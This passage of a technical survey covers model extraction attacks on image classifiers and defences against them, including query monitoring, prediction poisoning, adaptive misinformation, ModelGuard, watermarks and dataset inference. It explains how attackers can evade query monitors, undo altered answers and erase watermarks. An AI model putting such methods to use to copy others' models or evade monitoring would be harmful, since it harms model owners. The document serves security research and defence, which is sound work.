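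In this small case the observer could find the mask by trying every combination of earlier examples. The real method uses many more bits, combines the examples in a secret random way and flips a few bits of the result. Finding the combination is then an instance of Learning Parity with Noise, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The flipped bits are rare enough for the learner to recover what it needs.

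Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert learning is possible for noisy parity functions and, under a stronger version of the same assumption, for decision trees of moderate size, which classify an input by a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They point out that if the hidden model in an extraction attack belongs to such a class, an efficient program that monitors the queries can't use them to discover what the attacker is learning. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) examines this problem for defences that rely on observing queries.

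Canetti and Karchmer's result doesn't cover deep networks, including the image classifiers that Black-Box Ripper and BAM copy. It applies to classifiers that take bit strings as inputs, and the attacker's queries look ordinary only if ordinary inputs are uniformly random. A customer who sent random bits to a classifier of bird photographs would stand out immediately. The proof also depends on an unproven assumption about Learning Parity with Noise, and it applies to observers with limited computing power. It doesn't rule out defences that limit the number of queries every customer can send.

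Canetti and Karchmer also construct learners that can detect tampering with the answers, provided the learners have some correct examples for comparison. This protects the learner against a dishonest intermediary who alters the answers of an honest source, but the owner of a model controls the source itself.

*Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends covert learning to quantum settings that don't require an assumption about computational hardness. *Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) divides the queries among several servers, which hides the learner's aim as long as the servers don't all share their records. This gives an attacker little protection against a company that runs every copy of its model, because the company can combine the records.

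## Prediction poisoning and other changes to the model's answers

Detection requires telling attackers apart from honest customers. The model's owner can avoid this by changing the model's answers instead. The aim is to spoil the training of an attacker's model while keeping the answers useful to honest customers, who act on them rather than train on them.

### Hard labels and evolutionary search

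The simplest change is to return only the most probable class. The published experiments with Black-Box Ripper and BAM all used soft labels, so its effect on these attacks must be inferred from their fitness functions.

With hard labels, Black-Box Ripper's fitness V can only be 0 for a hit or 2 for a miss. All misses tie, so the program picks its ten elite vectors arbitrarily. The first hit ends the search, because 0 is below the limit of 0.02. In the earlier example, the starting image had a probability of 0.40 for "ship" and 0.30 for "aeroplane". Its hard label is "ship", so the search would stop after 30 queries and keep the image despite its low probability of being a ship.

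The evolutionary search therefore has no partial successes to build on. If the generator's images fall evenly into ten classes, the first 30 include one from the target class 96% of the time, and the attack becomes random sampling sorted by class. Its copies should then resemble those that Bărbălău and colleagues made without the search, which were 2 to 12 points less accurate. Training on hard labels should lower their accuracy a little more. For a class that turns up once in 1,000 images, 230 unguided queries would find an example only about 21% of the time.

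BAM fares worse with hard labels because their highest probability is always 1. Every image then has a fitness of −1, so the choice of 6,000 parents from 20,000 images is random and the substitute would train on unguided noise. The noise version of CloudLeak, which had soft labels, worked fairly well on Fashion-MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, so BAM might still produce a usable copy of a clothing classifier but probably not of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

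An attacker could rebuild a graded fitness score by sending noisy variants of each candidate and counting how many get a given label, much as Stealix averages over ten pictures. But ten variants give a share with a sampling error of up to 0.16, and telling a share of 0.49 from one of 0.53 takes more than 1,000 variants of each candidate. Far from the boundary, all the variants get the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from the count. The attacker can reach the boundary with fewer queries by skipping evolution, taking two images with different labels and repeatedly halving the line between them. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to a thousandth of the original distance. Hard labels therefore disable the fitness functions of both attacks, but an attacker can still find the boundary.

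Attacks that send photographs lose less. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) copied four classifiers with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries each. One of the classifiers recognises 256 kinds of objects (Caltech256), and another recognises 200 bird species (CUB200). In the last column, the attacker sent several shifted or rotated versions of each photograph and averaged their hard labels.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Soft labels | Hard labels | Averaged hard labels |
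|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% |

The loss is twice as large for the birds as for the objects, although the birds have fewer classes. Presumably the probabilities carry more information when the classes look alike. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports a similar range, from 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 to 23.4 on the birds. Hard labels therefore offer very little protection for a classifier with a few distinct classes if the attacker has suitable photographs. Sanyal and colleagues, whose data-free attack also works with hard labels, cite a theoretical argument that any reasonably accurate model leaks enough information to be extracted, even if it answers with hard labels or adds randomness.

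### What rounding leaves intact

An owner can also round the probabilities. Rounding to one decimal place changes the cat photograph's 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Evolutionary search needs little more than the most probable class and the rough size of its lead, and this rounding preserves both.

In the ship example, the best image of the first generation had probabilities of 0.70 for "ship", 0.20 for "aeroplane" and 0.0125 for each other class. Rounding turns the small values into zeros and changes V only from 0.131 to 0.130. The final image's probabilities of 0.90 and 0.06 round to 0.9 and 0.1, which puts V exactly at the limit of 0.02, so the search might need another generation. BAM's line of descendants had top probabilities of 0.90, 0.72, 0.49 and 0.43, which round to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and stay in the right order. BAM would have many ties to break, and it couldn't rank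 images with a top probability above 0.95, since they round to 1.0. But once some images fell below that level, selection would work again.

These are calculations, and nobody seems to have tested either attack on rounded answers.

Against Knockoff Nets, Tang and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to one decimal place lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.3% to 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.3% to 63.3% on the bird dataset. With 200 classes, most of the probabilities are small and round to zero. Rounding can also create ties for the highest probability. In their example, 0.12, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.31 become 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so the class with 0.26 now ties with the two that had 0.31.

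### Poisoning the training step

Hard labels and rounding remove information. Orekondy and colleagues, who had earlier built Knockoff Nets, instead alter the probabilities to push the substitute's training in the wrong direction.

For each class k, let $g_k$ be the change to the substitute's weights that most quickly raises the logarithm of its probability for that class. When the attacker trains on the victim's answer y, gradient descent moves the weights along

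$$u = \sum_k y_k\, g_k = G^\top y,$$

where the matrix G has one row $g_k$ per class. If the owner returns an altered answer $\tilde{y}$, the weights move along $G^\top \tilde{y}$. The owner picks the answer that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde{y}}{\lVert G^\top \tilde{y} \rVert} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y \rVert} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\tilde{y}_k - y_k| \le \epsilon,$$

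with probabilities that are still positive or zero and add up to one. The quantity to maximise equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two steps. The constraint limits the L1 distance, the sum of the changes over all classes. Moving 0.2 of probability from one class to another gives a distance of 0.4, and the largest possible distance is 2.

Suppose the substitute has only two weights and still gives cat, dog and fox equal probabilities, with $g_{cat}$ = (1, 0), $g_{dog}$ = (0, 1) and $g_{fox}$ = (−1, −1). The true answer of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 produces the step (0.56, 0.14). The program tries each answer that gives one class a probability of 1. Such an answer would turn the step by 14 degrees for cat, 76 for dog and 149 for fox, so the program blends the fox answer into the true one until it reaches the permitted distance ε. With ε = 0.4, the owner returns 0.51, 0.19 and 0.30.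 The step becomes (0.21, −0.11), which is 42 degrees off, and cat is still the most probable class. With ε = 0.9, the answer becomes 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. The step is then 131 degrees off and undoes some of the substitute's progress, but fox is now the most probable class, so an honest customer gets the wrong classification.

The owner doesn't know the substitute's weights, so the program computes G from a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a network with fixed random weights. They suspect that a poorly trained stand-in gives more useful gradients because its loss is still high.

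They tested the defence on six victims and four attacks. On MNIST, it lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point. It cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, and that of a copy made by altering a few real digits from 87.3% to 35.7%. For the bird classifier, the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the victim's fell by 2 points.

Prediction poisoning has a limited effect on a single training step. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, changing the answers by an L1 distance of about 1 turned the steps by 25 degrees on average, even though the owner knew the substitute's weights. A step turned by 25 degrees still makes 91% as much progress in the original direction. The average angle exceeded 90 degrees only at the maximum distance of 2.

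The attacker's best response was to ignore the probabilities and train on the top label alone. This almost completely defeated the version of the defence that never changes the top label. An attacker can do the same against any defence that always preserves the top label, so such a defence can't protect a model better than returning only the top label would. The unrestricted version of the defence still lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy by 9 points, because some of the top labels it returned were false. Repeated queries, other architectures and other training methods didn't help the attacker.

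### Gradient redirection

Prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient for every class, which is slow for a victim with hundreds of them. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, found a faster method. The owner chooses a direction z and looks for the permitted answer whose training step goes furthest along it. The objective is

$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \; (G^\top \tilde{y}) \cdot z = \max_{\tilde{y}} \sum_k \tilde{y}_k\, (g_k \cdot z),$$

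which is linear in $\tilde{y}$. Every class has a fixed score, $g_k \cdot z$, and the best answer takes ε/2 of probability from the classes with the lowest scores and gives it to the class with the highest. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this simple rule is optimal. They also compute all the scores together, at roughly the cost of three more passes through the network, however many classes there are.

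If z points directly against the true step in the small example, then z = (−0.56, −0.14), and the scores are −0.56 for cat, −0.14 for dog and 0.70 for fox. With ε = 0.4, the owner moves 0.2 from cat to fox and returns 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30. The altered step keeps 24% of the original progress, compared with 31% under prediction poisoning, but its angle is smaller (35 degrees instead of 42). In tests on real networks, gradient redirection did better on both measures.

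The full defence, GRAD², uses the same direction z, a list of ones, for every image. This direction has no special meaning, but keeping it constant lets the alterations to different answers add up over the whole training run. They could cancel out if z changed with each image.

When the attacker had photographs from the victim's domain and the defence was allowed to lower the victim's accuracy by one percentage point, the defence raised the error rate of the CIFAR-10 copy from 9.0% to 16.4%. Prediction poisoning raised it to 12.6%. For the birds, the error rate rose from 40.3% to 54.1%, and to 49.6% with prediction poisoning. The next table gives the copy's error rate when the average L1 distance is limited instead.

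| Victim | No defence | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| CUB200 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% |

The defence barely affects the copy as long as the probabilities stay close to the true ones. It starts to matter when the owner moves about a quarter of the probability to other classes, a distance of 0.5. Accuracy drops by only one point because most of the top labels stay the same, so it understates how much the probabilities change.

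GRAD² also assumes that the owner knows the attacker's queries. It trains its stand-in network on them, and in the experiments it receives them all in one batch. In a running service, the queries arrive one by one among those of honest customers, so the owner would have to keep retraining the stand-in on mixed traffic.

### False answers for unfamiliar inputs

Both of these defences alter the answers to everyone. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes giving false answers only to inputs unlike the victim's training data. Attackers without suitable photographs send many such inputs, and the victim tends to be less confident about them.

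The owner trains a second network to be wrong. Its loss for a training image with the true class y is −ln(1 − $\hat{f}_y$), which is smallest when it gives the true class a probability of zero. The interface then mixes the victim's answer f with the false answer $\hat{f}$:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{max} - \tau)}},$$

where $y_{max}$ is the victim's highest probability and τ is a threshold that the owner sets. With ν = 1000, the formula works almost like a switch. If τ is 0.70, an image with a top probability of 0.71 has α = 0.00005 and gets the true answer. One with 0.69 has α = 0.99995 and gets the false one. To separate the two kinds of input more clearly, the owner also trains the victim to spread its probability evenly on a collection of unrelated pictures.

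The defence less than doubles the computation per query. According to Kariyappa and Qureshi, it can lower the accuracy of a copy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. In their most striking comparison, on a classifier of 17 kinds of flowers, the copy reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. But both defences ran at a setting that lowered the victim's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, a loss of about 7 points for honest users.

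Neither evolutionary attack has been tested against this defence, but the outcome should depend on how confident the false answers are. BAM searches for images with a low top probability, which are the ones that fall below the threshold τ. If the false answers are confident, BAM will rank those images as poor, and its population will stay just above τ, some way from the decision boundary. If the false answers are spread over many classes, BAM will select those images and fill its training set with false labels. Both outcomes hurt the attacker. Black-Box Ripper keeps only images with a top probability of about 0.87 or more, and the defence leaves true answers at that level unchanged. Confident false answers could end its searches early with a wrong label, while diffuse ones would make it continue searching until it found a true answer. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest giving true and false answers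 the same distribution of confidence so that attackers can't tell them apart, which should also help against Black-Box Ripper.

The defence does little against an attacker who has photographs from the victim's domain. The same is true of EDM, a related method that Sanyal and colleagues describe, in which the owner answers with several varied models that disagree on unfamiliar inputs. MISLEADER also uses an ensemble but drops the assumption that attack queries look unfamiliar. The argument for this is that owners now train models on such varied data that few inputs are unfamiliar to the models, and that an attacker with a small query budget has good reason to stay close to the victim's domain.

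In the MISLEADER defence, the model's owner distils the original model into several networks of different designs and answers customers with the ensemble. The ensemble is trained to match the original model on ordinary inputs while making a simulated copy that learns from its answers perform badly. The owner uses altered versions of the training images to simulate the attacker's queries. The two goals conflict most on inputs from the original model's domain, because a correct and informative answer to an honest customer is also a good training example for a copy.

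### Recovering the clean answers

The attackers described so far either trusted the altered probabilities or discarded them. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that tries to undo the alteration before training. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains small models and applies the defence to their answers to get pairs of clean and altered answers. Another network learns from these pairs to turn altered answers back into clean ones. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* also presents a framework for overcoming defences that alter answers.

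An attacker who knows the alteration rule can in principle recover the clean answers exactly if each one has its own altered version. When several clean answers lead to the same altered version, the attacker's best guess is their average. For example, if clean answers of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.75 for "cat" are equally likely and all produce the same altered answer, the attacker would guess 0.67, and more computation would not improve that guess.

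Tang and colleagues base their defence on this fact. Let h be the conditional entropy of the clean answers, which measures how uncertain they remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. For N answers with C classes each, they prove that any recovered answers $\tilde{Y}$ differ from the clean ones Y by at least

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{Y} - Y \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\; e^{2h/(NC)}.$$

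A defence that raises h therefore limits every recovery method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. ModelGuard-S, the stronger of their two versions, does this by giving many different images the same answer:

1. Keep a list of stored answers for each class, in the order of their arrival.
2. For a new image, look up the list for its most probable class and return the first stored answer within the L1 distance ε.
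3. If none is close enough, store the image's true answer at the end of the list and return it.

If ε is 0.4 and the cat photograph comes first, the owner stores its answer of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A second photograph has a clean answer of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which is 0.28 away, so the owner returns the stored answer. A third has a clean answer of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which is 0.48 away, so the owner stores that answer too. A fourth has a clean answer of 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06, which is much closer to the third photograph's answer, but the owner still returns the first stored answer because it is within ε, at 0.38 away. If the owner always returned the nearest stored answer, the reply to an old image could change whenever a new answer was stored, and the change would roughly reveal the image's clean answer.

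The first customer to trigger a new entry receives an exact answer, which an attacker can recognise because it has not appeared before. This matters little if all customers share the lists, but if each account had its own lists, an attacker could collect exact answers by opening many accounts.

The other version, ModelGuard-W, alters each answer to increase the substitute's loss and assumes that the attacker won't try to recover the original. Both versions keep the top label, and the experiments set ε to 1.0. The table shows the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies of the bird classifier under four treatments of the answers.

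| Defence | Answers used as given | Top label only | D-DAE | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Hard labels | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% |
| Rounding | 63.3% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Prediction poisoning, top label kept | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
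| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

D-DAE recovers about half of the performance that the copy loses to prediction poisoning. Against several other defences, it makes the copy worse than if the attacker had used the altered answers as they were. Tang and colleagues' lookup table pairs clean answers with their altered versions. For each answer received, the attacker averages the clean answers whose altered versions match it. This completely undoes prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation but barely helps against ModelGuard-S.

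The lookup results, though, are an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve. To keep the table manageable, Tang and colleagues fill it with answers close to each query's true clean answer, which is what the attacker is trying to find out. Without this help, the best attack on adaptive misinformation produces a copy with 52.1% accuracy, about the same as the 53.0% for ModelGuard-S. The evidence that older defences fail when an attacker tries to recover the clean answers is therefore strong for prediction poisoning, where D-DAE is enough to show it, and weaker for adaptive misinformation.

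ModelGuard-S also protects the bird classifier no better than hard labels do, since the best attack on hard labels reached 53.3%. But it gives customers some information about probabilities, with a maximum L1 distance of 1.0, compared with 1.99 for hard labels. On CIFAR-10, the strongest copy's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 85.4%, too little to deter anyone who wants a free classifier.

Tang and colleagues didn't test evolutionary attacks, but ModelGuard-S should hinder them almost as much as returning only hard labels would. If the first stored "ship" answer is fully confident, the answer for any later image with a "ship" probability of at least 0.5 lies within a distance of 1.0 from it, so the attacker gets the same reply for all these images. BAM couldn't rank them, and Black-Box Ripper would accept an image with a "ship" probability of 0.5 as a certain ship.

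### What honest users lose

Many customers need the model's probabilities as well as its top label. A hospital might send uncertain cases to a specialist, and a factory might weigh the probability of a defect against the price of the part. The probabilities should be calibrated for such decisions, which means that about 80% of the answers given with a probability of 0.8 are correct.

The experiments measure the harm to customers mainly by accuracy and L1 distance, neither of which shows whether the probabilities are still calibrated. Suppose a clinic uses a skin classifier and refers every patient with at least a 10% probability of cancer. For the first harmless case, ModelGuard-S stores probabilities of 0.98 for "benign" and 0.02 for "malignant". A later patient's probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48. The L1 distance between the two answers is 0.92, within the limit of 1.0, so the clinic receives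 the stored answer and doesn't refer the patient. The top label is still "benign", so the measured accuracy stays the same.

Adaptive misinformation does the most harm in unusual cases, where an honest customer most needs to know that the model is unsure. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.5 points for the three victims with the most classes, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Images from a hospital with a different camera might fall below the confidence threshold much more often and receive answers from a network trained to give wrong ones. Stricter settings lower accuracy even on familiar images. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents a hard-label attack, reports that the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.6% without the defence to 85.1% at the strictest threshold.

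Mazeika and colleagues argue that withholding probabilities also harms honest users and makes it harder for outsiders to examine the models. They note that in 2022 the language-model services of OpenAI and AI21 Studio returned only the top 2% and 0.03% of the probabilities, respectively. They see slight alterations as a way to release more probabilities. But their own results show that slight alterations hardly slow an attacker, and larger ones give customers unreliable numbers. Customers who receive only a hard label know that the confidence is missing, but they can't tell an altered probability from a real one.

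## Watermarks and other evidence that a model was copied

An owner who neither detects an attack nor alters the model's answers to hinder copying can still try to prove afterwards that a rival's model is a copy. The owner queries the suspect model and looks for behaviour that an independently trained model wouldn't show. Such evidence can support a claim against the attacker, and the prospect of a claim may deter some attackers, but it doesn't prevent copying. The owner also has to find the copy before testing it, and can't test one that the attacker only uses privately, for example to compute adversarial examples.

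### Why planted answers vanish

A watermark is a set of secret inputs with planted answers. The owner might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1, label them "9" and mix them into the training data. The trained model still classifies ordinary digits correctly but labels a 1 with the square as "9". A model trained independently is very unlikely to do this, so the owner can send the secret pictures to a suspect model and count how often it gives the planted answers.

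This works when a thief takes the model's file, because the weights contain the watermark. It tends to fail against extraction, because the attacker's queries rarely contain the square. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the loss with a tiny model. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the correct class is 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner also plants the answer 1 for every input with $x_2 = -1$, a value that ordinary inputs never have. The victim computes

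$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1,$$

where R replaces negative numbers with zero, and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs the formula simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct. For $x_2 = -1$ it gives $x_1$, so the planted answer also comes out.

An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs gets a copy that computes $0.96R(x_1) + 1.08R(x_2) - 1$, which is nearly the same function as the original on such inputs. But when $x_2 = -1$, the result is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and does not reproduce the watermark.

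Jia and colleagues found a similar separation in a small digit classifier. Pictures with the white square activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits did, and different ones. The victim had in effect learned two tasks, and an attacker who sends ordinary digits copies only the task of classifying those digits.

### Tying the watermark to the real task

As a remedy, Jia and colleagues propose entangled watermarks, which make the model use the same features for the secret pictures as for the real task. An attacker who copies the features that identify real 9s should then copy the planted answers too.

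The training objective has two parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy, which rewards correct answers on ordinary pictures and planted answers on secret ones. The second rewards the model for mixing, in every layer, the features of secret pictures with those of real pictures from the planted class. The owner measures this mixing with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which compares each picture's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all the pictures.

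Suppose a secret picture has two neighbours, another secret picture at distance 1 and a real 9 at distance 3. Closeness at distance d is $e^{-d^2}$, so the other secret picture accounts for 0.9997 of the total closeness. The loss is the negative natural log of this share, or 0.0003. If the real 9 moves to distance 1, the share drops to one half and the loss rises to 0.69. The owner wants this loss to be high, so the program multiplies it by a weight and subtracts the result from the cross-entropy. A larger weight makes the watermark more durable but the model less accurate.

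Jia and colleagues tested the method by training a copy of each victim on the victim's labels for its own training data. The last two columns give the share of secret inputs for which the copy gave the planted answer, minus the share for a model without a watermark. The accuracy loss is relative to a victim with an ordinary watermark.

| Data set | Victim's loss of accuracy | Ordinary watermark in the copy | Entangled watermark in the copy |
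|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 points | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger network | 3.3 points | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken commands | 0.6 points | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 points | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 points | 8.3% | 21.6% |

On average, 38.4% of the entangled watermark survived, compared with 5.8% of the ordinary one, and entangling lowered accuracy by 0.81 points. Jia and colleagues calculate that even the CIFAR-10 rate would support a claim of copying with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. But that rate had a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so some copies would contain hardly any trace of the watermark. The CIFAR-10 watermark was also weak in the victim model, which gave the planted answer only 25.7% of the time.

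### Testing for traces of the training data

A watermark has to be in place before the attack. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, propose a test that also works for models already in use. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from its training images. If a copy reproduces the victim's boundary, it should also keep an unusual distance from the victim's training images, even though the attacker never saw them. The test has four steps:

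1. Take equal numbers of images from the owner's private training set and from a public collection.
2. Starting from each image, move in a random direction in small steps until the suspect model's answer changes, and record the distance. Repeat this for 30 directions.
3. Convert each image's 30 distances into one score, using a small network trained beforehand on the victim's own distances.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the private images score differently from the public ones in the expected direction.

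The second step needs only hard labels. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries, many of them nearly identical, so a suspect who runs a detector like PRADA might block the owner.

A simplified example with one distance per image shows how the t-test works. Suppose the distances are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for five private images and 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for five public ones. The means are 8 and 6, and each group has a variance of 2.5. The test statistic is

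$$t = \frac{8 - 6}{\sqrt{2.5/5 + 2.5/5}} = 2,$$

which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.04. If the suspect model treated both kinds of image alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 4% of such samples.

The p-value doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the model is a copy. Suppose an owner tests 100 models, five of them copies, and makes an accusation whenever p is below 0.05. Even if the test catches all five copies, it will also flag about five of the 95 models that aren't copies, so about half of the accusations would be false. A low p-value also doesn't show what caused the difference. If the private photographs are sharper than the public ones, any good classifier might place them further from its boundary. A high p-value doesn't rule out copying, because five images may be too few to reveal a real difference.

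Using ten private images, Maini and colleagues tested copies of a CIFAR-10 model made by querying the victim with unlabelled photographs chosen for their similarity to CIFAR-10. These copies had p-values of about 0.0001, compared with 0.675 for an independent model. For CIFAR-100, copies made with the same photographs had p-values of about 0.1, too high to support an accusation. Revealing up to 50 private images raised the confidence above 99% for most of the attacks.

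### Copies trained only on generated images

Whether an ordinary watermark carries over to the copy should depend on how the attacker chooses the images. Black-Box Ripper's generator will seldom draw a white square in the right place, so the copy should usually lack the watermark. But if the generator can draw the square, the search might find it, because the square is an easy way to raise the probability of "9". BAM can produce any pattern of pixels, but its fitness function favours images that the victim classifies with low confidence, which would steer it away from a square that makes the victim confident.

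An entangled watermark should survive copying to the extent that the evolved images activate the same features as real pictures of the planted class. Dataset inference works only if the copy reproduces the victim's decision boundary around real photographs. BAM's CIFAR-10 copy misclassified a quarter of the test photographs, and a misclassified image has no useful distance to the boundary. The owner would therefore probably have to reveal more private images to test this copy than to test one made with photographs.

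There seems to be no published test of these methods on copies made by Black-Box Ripper or BAM. For dataset inference, the closest test is by Maini and colleagues, who used copies trained only on synthetic images and got p-values of about 0.01 with ten private images. But the attacker in that test had the victim's weights and could compute exact gradients.

Tests of watermarks usually use real images. The main extraction attacks in *ComMark* (2025), for example, start from the victim's training data or from public photographs. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, as it tests ten watermarks against DFME's generated images as well.

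DeepTracer's secret pictures are collages. The owner picks four classes that together cover much of the victim's feature space, shrinks one image from each to a quarter of its size and combines them. All the collages get the same planted label, the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability for them. During training, an extra loss term pulls the collages towards real images of that class. The owner then makes a trial copy and keeps the 2,000 collages that work best on it, leaving out any to which the unmarked model also gives the planted label. *T2S* (2026) simulates the extraction during the victim's training, which also helps the watermark survive a Knockoff Nets attack.

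Each cell in the table gives the copy's accuracy, followed by the share of secret pictures that received the planted answer. All the attacks used soft labels. MEA-Defender is an earlier watermark that combines images from two classes.

| Watermark | Fashion-MNIST, Knockoff Nets | Fashion-MNIST, DFME | CIFAR-10, Knockoff Nets | CIFAR-10, DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small block of pixels | 83.1% / 38.9% | 68.4% / 98.7% | 80.8% / 9.1% | 59.6% / 31.8% |
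| Entangled | 49.1% / 0.0% | 29.4% / 0.0% | 66.5% / 13.0% | 17.8% / 1.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 64.5% / 91.2% | 44.0% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 92.2% | 23.9% / 38.3% |
| DeepTracer | 87.2% / 100% | 70.0% / 100% | 75.9% / 98.8% | 25.9% / 100% |

The entangled watermark did much worse here than in its original test, where the attacker had the victim's own training images. The MEA-Defender watermark survived in copies made with photographs but disappeared from the Fashion-MNIST copy made with generated images, so a watermark that survives one kind of query may not survive the other.

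The watermark that used a simple block of pixels survived copying by DFME better than copying with photographs, possibly because DFME trains its generator to produce images on which the victim and the copy disagree. These can include images to which the victim gives a planted answer that the copy hasn't learned. The evolutionary attacks don't use this feedback, so DFME is an imperfect guide to whether a watermark would survive them.

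DeepTracer's result on Fashion-MNIST is more convincing than its result on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 copy is nearly worthless at 25.9% accuracy, and it could pass the watermark test just by assigning most images to the planted class. The Fashion-MNIST copy has 70% accuracy, which it couldn't reach if it assigned most images to one class.

A different approach plants the watermark in the answers to the attacker's own queries. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scheme, DAWN, which returns false answers to a small fraction of queries and records them as evidence. This should work with evolved images too, since BAM trains on every answer and Black-Box Ripper would keep a false answer if it confidently named the chosen class.

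### Removing the watermark

An attacker can also try to erase a watermark after copying the model. Jia and colleagues found entangled watermarks hard to erase by pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. To push the watermark below 20%, the attacker had to give up more than 40 points of accuracy.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) developed a much more effective attack in *Class-feature Watermark*. Most secret pictures are ordinary images with something added and a new label, so a decision boundary must run between the original and the altered version. The attacker takes a small set of images from the victim's domain, adds strong adversarial noise to some of them and labels the noisy ones at random. Retraining the copy on the full set scrambles the regions where a watermark is likely to be, while the correct labels on the unaltered images preserve the copy's performance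 on its real task. An extra term in the training loss pushes the last layer away from its old weights.

The attack cut the success rates of existing watermarks by at least 88.8%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the entangled watermark's success by 91.3% with only a 0.5% loss of accuracy. The attacker needed 5% of the domain's images, which someone who copied the model with evolved images alone wouldn't have. No one has tested whether generated images could replace them.

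Xiao and colleagues also propose a watermark designed to withstand their attack. The owner trains the model to assign a single class to a varied collection of images from outside its task. These images aren't altered versions of ordinary ones, so there is no boundary of the kind the attack targets. At least 70.2% of this watermark survived extraction followed by the removal attack. The same team designed both the attack and the defence, so an attack aimed at the new watermark might do better.

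DeepTracer withstood pruning and several kinds of retraining, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test their attack on it. The attack worked on MEA-Defender, which also builds its secret pictures by combining classes, so DeepTracer may be vulnerable too.

### Accusing an innocent model

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that dataset inference can flag an honest competitor who trained on different images of the same kind. They start from the simplified linear model that Maini and colleagues used to justify the test. In that model, each input has a few informative numbers and D numbers of pure noise, and the test works because a classifier partly memorises the noise in its training data.

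Maini and colleagues proved that the test becomes almost certain to succeed as D grows. Szyller and colleagues reply that when the informative part is weak, so much noise ruins the classifier. With D = 1,000, its accuracy is at most 62%. With D = 10, the classifier can be accurate, but the probability of a false accusation exceeds

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the size of the training set and k is the number of private images revealed. For 50,000 training images, this gives 49% if the owner reveals ten of them and still 31% if the owner reveals 10,000.

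These percentages apply only to that simplified case, but Szyller and colleagues prove that false accusations can occur with non-linear models too, and they report finding them in experiments. They also found that a thief who had the owner's data could avoid detection through adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training set. Doing so lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points.

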